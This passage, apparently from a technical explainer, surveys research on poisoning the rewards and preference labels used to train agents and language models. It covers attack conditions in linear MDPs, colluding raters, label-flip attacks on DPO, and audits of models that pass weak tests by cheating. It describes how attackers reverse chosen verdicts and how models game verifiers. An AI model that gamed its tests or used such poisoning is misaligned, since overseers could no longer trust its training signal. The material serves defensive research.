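Suppose an agent can write short, medium or long replies, and the learner assumes that the average reward changes in a straight line with length. The attacker wants medium replies and leaves their ratings alone, so that there is nothing left to change once the agent writes only medium replies. But a straight line can't peak in the middle, so however the attacker changes the other ratings, short or long replies will look at least as good as medium ones. An attacker who wants short replies only has to make the line slope downward as length increases.

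Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turn this idea into a test for linear Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, an action affects the next situation as well as the reward. In a linear one, both effects are weighted sums of known features, as with length in the example. The test searches for false rewards that meet two conditions:

- In every situation that the attacker's target behaviour reaches, the rewards for that behaviour stay the same.
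- In each of those situations, every other action has a lower long-term value than the target action, by a margin of at least ε.

If the largest possible ε is positive, the attacker can succeed with an amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, at least one standard learning algorithm resists any attack that uses so little tampering, even though it was not designed for security. The two-library problem is vulnerable because the attacker can make A look 0.4 worse than B without tampering with B's rewards.

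The researchers checked the predictions on simulated control tasks, using linear features that a neural network had learned. For each task, they collected 100 versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as resistant.

| Task | Vulnerable versions where the attack reached its goal | Resistant versions where the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot) | 100% | 91% |
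| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The same task could fall into either class, because the neural network learned different features each time. Resistance therefore depends on how a learner represents a task, and it may disappear after retraining. It also applies to one target at a time, so the agent that can't learn to prefer medium replies might still learn to prefer long ones. A language model's features change throughout training, so an operator can't yet rely on this protection.

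### When many raters are hostile

In the bandit results, an attacker may have changed any reward, regardless of who sent it. An operator with many raters can also use the pattern of agreement among them. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that this works even when most raters are hostile and colluding.

In this model, n raters judge n items, and at least a fraction α of the raters are reliable. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one large group. Hostile raters may form other groups, but there can be at most 1/α groups of that size, or three if α is 0.3. The manager rates a few random items and keeps the group that agrees best with those ratings.

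If reliable raters are a minority, the manager's own ratings are essential, because the attackers could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items. The manager then couldn't tell from the raters' ratings alone which group was honest. Everitt and colleagues' proof about corrupted rewards uses a similar symmetry.

To find the best fraction β of the items while losing at most ε in average quality, the manager needs a number of ratings proportional to 1/(βε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. This number doesn't grow with the number of raters or items. For the best tenth of the items and an ε of 0.1, it is about 1,000. But each rater must provide a number of ratings proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of reliable raters. If α is 0.3, that is 3.7 million ratings, though Steinhardt and colleagues say this figure is probably higher than necessary.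 Halving α multiplies the figure by eight, so someone who lowers α by opening many accounts makes the problem much harder for the operator.

The method also needs raters to judge randomly chosen items. Users of an agent rate their own conversations, so an operator would have to send copies of replies to a panel of raters. This raises privacy problems because one customer's work would be shown to another.

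Without any verified ratings, a learner can limit the harm from corrupted feedback but not remove it. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that asks people to compare outcomes while an attacker reverses some of the answers. Its bound on regret has one term for ordinary learning and another proportional to the amount of corruption. The learner tries to improve only the worst share of outcomes, which makes it more vulnerable to corruption. If it considers the worst 5% instead of all outcomes, the ordinary term grows by a factor of about 4.5 and the corruption term by a factor of 20.

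### Where a false label does most harm

A budget goes further if the operator checks the feedback that would mislead the learner most. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate this for pairs of responses, one of which a rater preferred. For a simple model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, reversing the preference changes the training step by an amount proportional to

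‖ψ(preferred) − ψ(rejected)‖,

the distance between the two responses' features. The distance is the same whichever response the rater preferred, so an attacker can't lower it by reversing the label. The operator can calculate it for every pair before training.

Yang and colleagues use the score to discard pairs. In one experiment they reversed the 48,000 highest-scoring labels out of 160,000 and measured the trained model's distance from one trained on clean labels. The distance was 0.155 with ordinary training and 0.018 after removing the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs. This was the best case for the defence, because it removed exactly the pairs the attacker had chosen. Against an attacker who chose labels to push the model towards a particular target, a penalty on large changes gave a distance of 0.130, and adding removal lowered it to 0.118. When few labels were reversed, discarding so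 much honest data could do more harm than the attack.

An operator could send the high-scoring pairs to a reviewer instead of discarding them, although Yang and colleagues did not test this. The score could also miss some serious cases. For example, two programs that differ only in whether they check security certificates may have almost identical features, yet the wrong preference between them could teach an agent to write insecure code.

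Automatic tests need audits too, because a model can learn to pass a test without doing the task. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that these cases can't be identified from the training record. If a test accepts both correct and incorrect answers, the record of prompts, answers and passes is the same regardless of which accepted answers are incorrect. A method that uses only this record therefore can't guarantee fewer incorrect answers without risking fewer correct ones too. The operator has to check at least some of the passes independently of the test.

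Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested which passes to audit in real language-model training. Their training method has the model write a group of 16 answers to each programming problem. It then reinforces each answer according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. An answer that passes the weak test earns 3.5 and one that fails earns 0.5. Suppose a single answer passes by cheating:

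- If the other 15 fail, the average is 0.69, and the cheat is 2.81 above it.
- If 14 others pass and one fails, the average is 3.31, and the cheat is only 0.19 above it.

A lone cheat gets 15 times as much reinforcement, so checking it is the most useful. The size of the penalty also matters. If the operator gives the lone cheat the failing reward of 0.5, all 16 answers score the same and the model learns nothing from the group. A reward of −2.5 puts the cheat 2.81 below the average, which exactly reverses the original reinforcement.

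In these experiments, about a quarter of the answers were cheats at the start, and the budget allowed checks on a third of the passes. When Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest passes first, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. When they audited groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, 36–52% of answers were cheats near the end. The targeted audits also used about half as many checks, because fewer passes were left to audit as cheating declined. But when a caught cheat received only the ordinary failing reward, targeting groups with few passes worked no better than choosing groups at random.

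### A policy for spending the checks

No experiment combines all these results, but together they suggest how an operator might divide a limited budget.

1. Estimate what each piece of feedback could change. A check is worth its cost if the chance that the verdict is wrong, times the harm of learning from it, times the chance of catching the error exceeds the price. Suppose a check costs $3 and catches 90% of errors, and 1% of verdicts are wrong. If the harm would be $500, the check saves $4.50 on average and is worth making. If the feedback affects only one user's agent and the harm would be $10, it saves 9 cents.
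2. Check a random sample from every account, and keep the selection secret. This shows how common errors are, and an attacker can't avoid it by making false ratings look unimportant.
3. Use the rest of the budget where a false verdict would teach the most, such as lone passes, high-scoring pairs and subjects that few other people have rated.
4. When a check overturns a verdict, train on the corrected one and examine the account's other ratings.
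5. Limit how far unverified feedback can move the agent from what verified feedback supports. Secure-BARBAR does this for averages, and the influence limiter does it for individual raters.

The random sample works much better if the operator knows who sent each rating. Suppose one account casts 200 false votes and the operator checks 2% of all votes. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%, and the operator can then remove all 200. If the attacker spreads the votes evenly over 40 accounts, the operator is just as likely to catch at least one vote, but catches only about four of the accounts on average. Removing all the votes from those four still leaves around 180 false votes.

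### From bandits to language-model agents

Li and colleagues' experiments show that selective checking can work for language models, but the experiments used a full test suite that gave the right answer within seconds. Such a test suite is seldom available for live feedback on an agent's work.

A language model also has more than two options, and each subject that people ask about is closer to a separate bandit problem. An operator learns little about date-handling code from verified ratings of recipes, just as honest votes on other subjects didn't offset the votes about imaginary animals. If 1,000 subjects each needed 222 checks, the total would be 222,000. The averages also change as software libraries and users change, so the operator can't check for a while and then stop, as Secure-ETC does. An operator can reduce the number of checks by testing each new version of the agent instead of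 each rating, as the sealed gate for the Atari programs did.

True verdicts can also arrive late. If Ines's date function fails only on 29 February, it may be years before anyone discovers the mistake. The operator can wait and learn from feedback about old versions, or use a quicker sign of success, which an attacker may be able to fake.

The effort each check takes matters more for agents than in the theory. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to judge a piece of code, 222 checks take about 56 hours. At a gap of 0.05, the 22,100 checks would take about 5,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work. If one check counts as much as one unit of lost reward, Rangi and colleagues' worst-case bound implies that the number of checks plus the regret over T rounds must be at least on the order of T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds.

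Finally, all these guarantees assume that a verified reward is correct, but engineers, test suites and LLM judges make mistakes. If the mistakes are random, the learner can compensate with more checks. Suppose each rating of the two libraries is either 0 or 1, and a checker gets 10% of them wrong at random. The verified averages become 0.82 and 0.42, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, and the learner needs 346 checks instead of 222.

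Consistent mistakes are worse because more reviews only make the learner surer of the wrong answer. This would happen if reviewers overlooked the flaws in library B and gave it 0.95 on average. An attacker could also reverse a chosen quarter of the verdicts on each library to bring both averages to 0.65, and no number of further checks would then distinguish the libraries. If the libraries' averages differed by only 0.05, reversing 2.5% of the verdicts would be enough.
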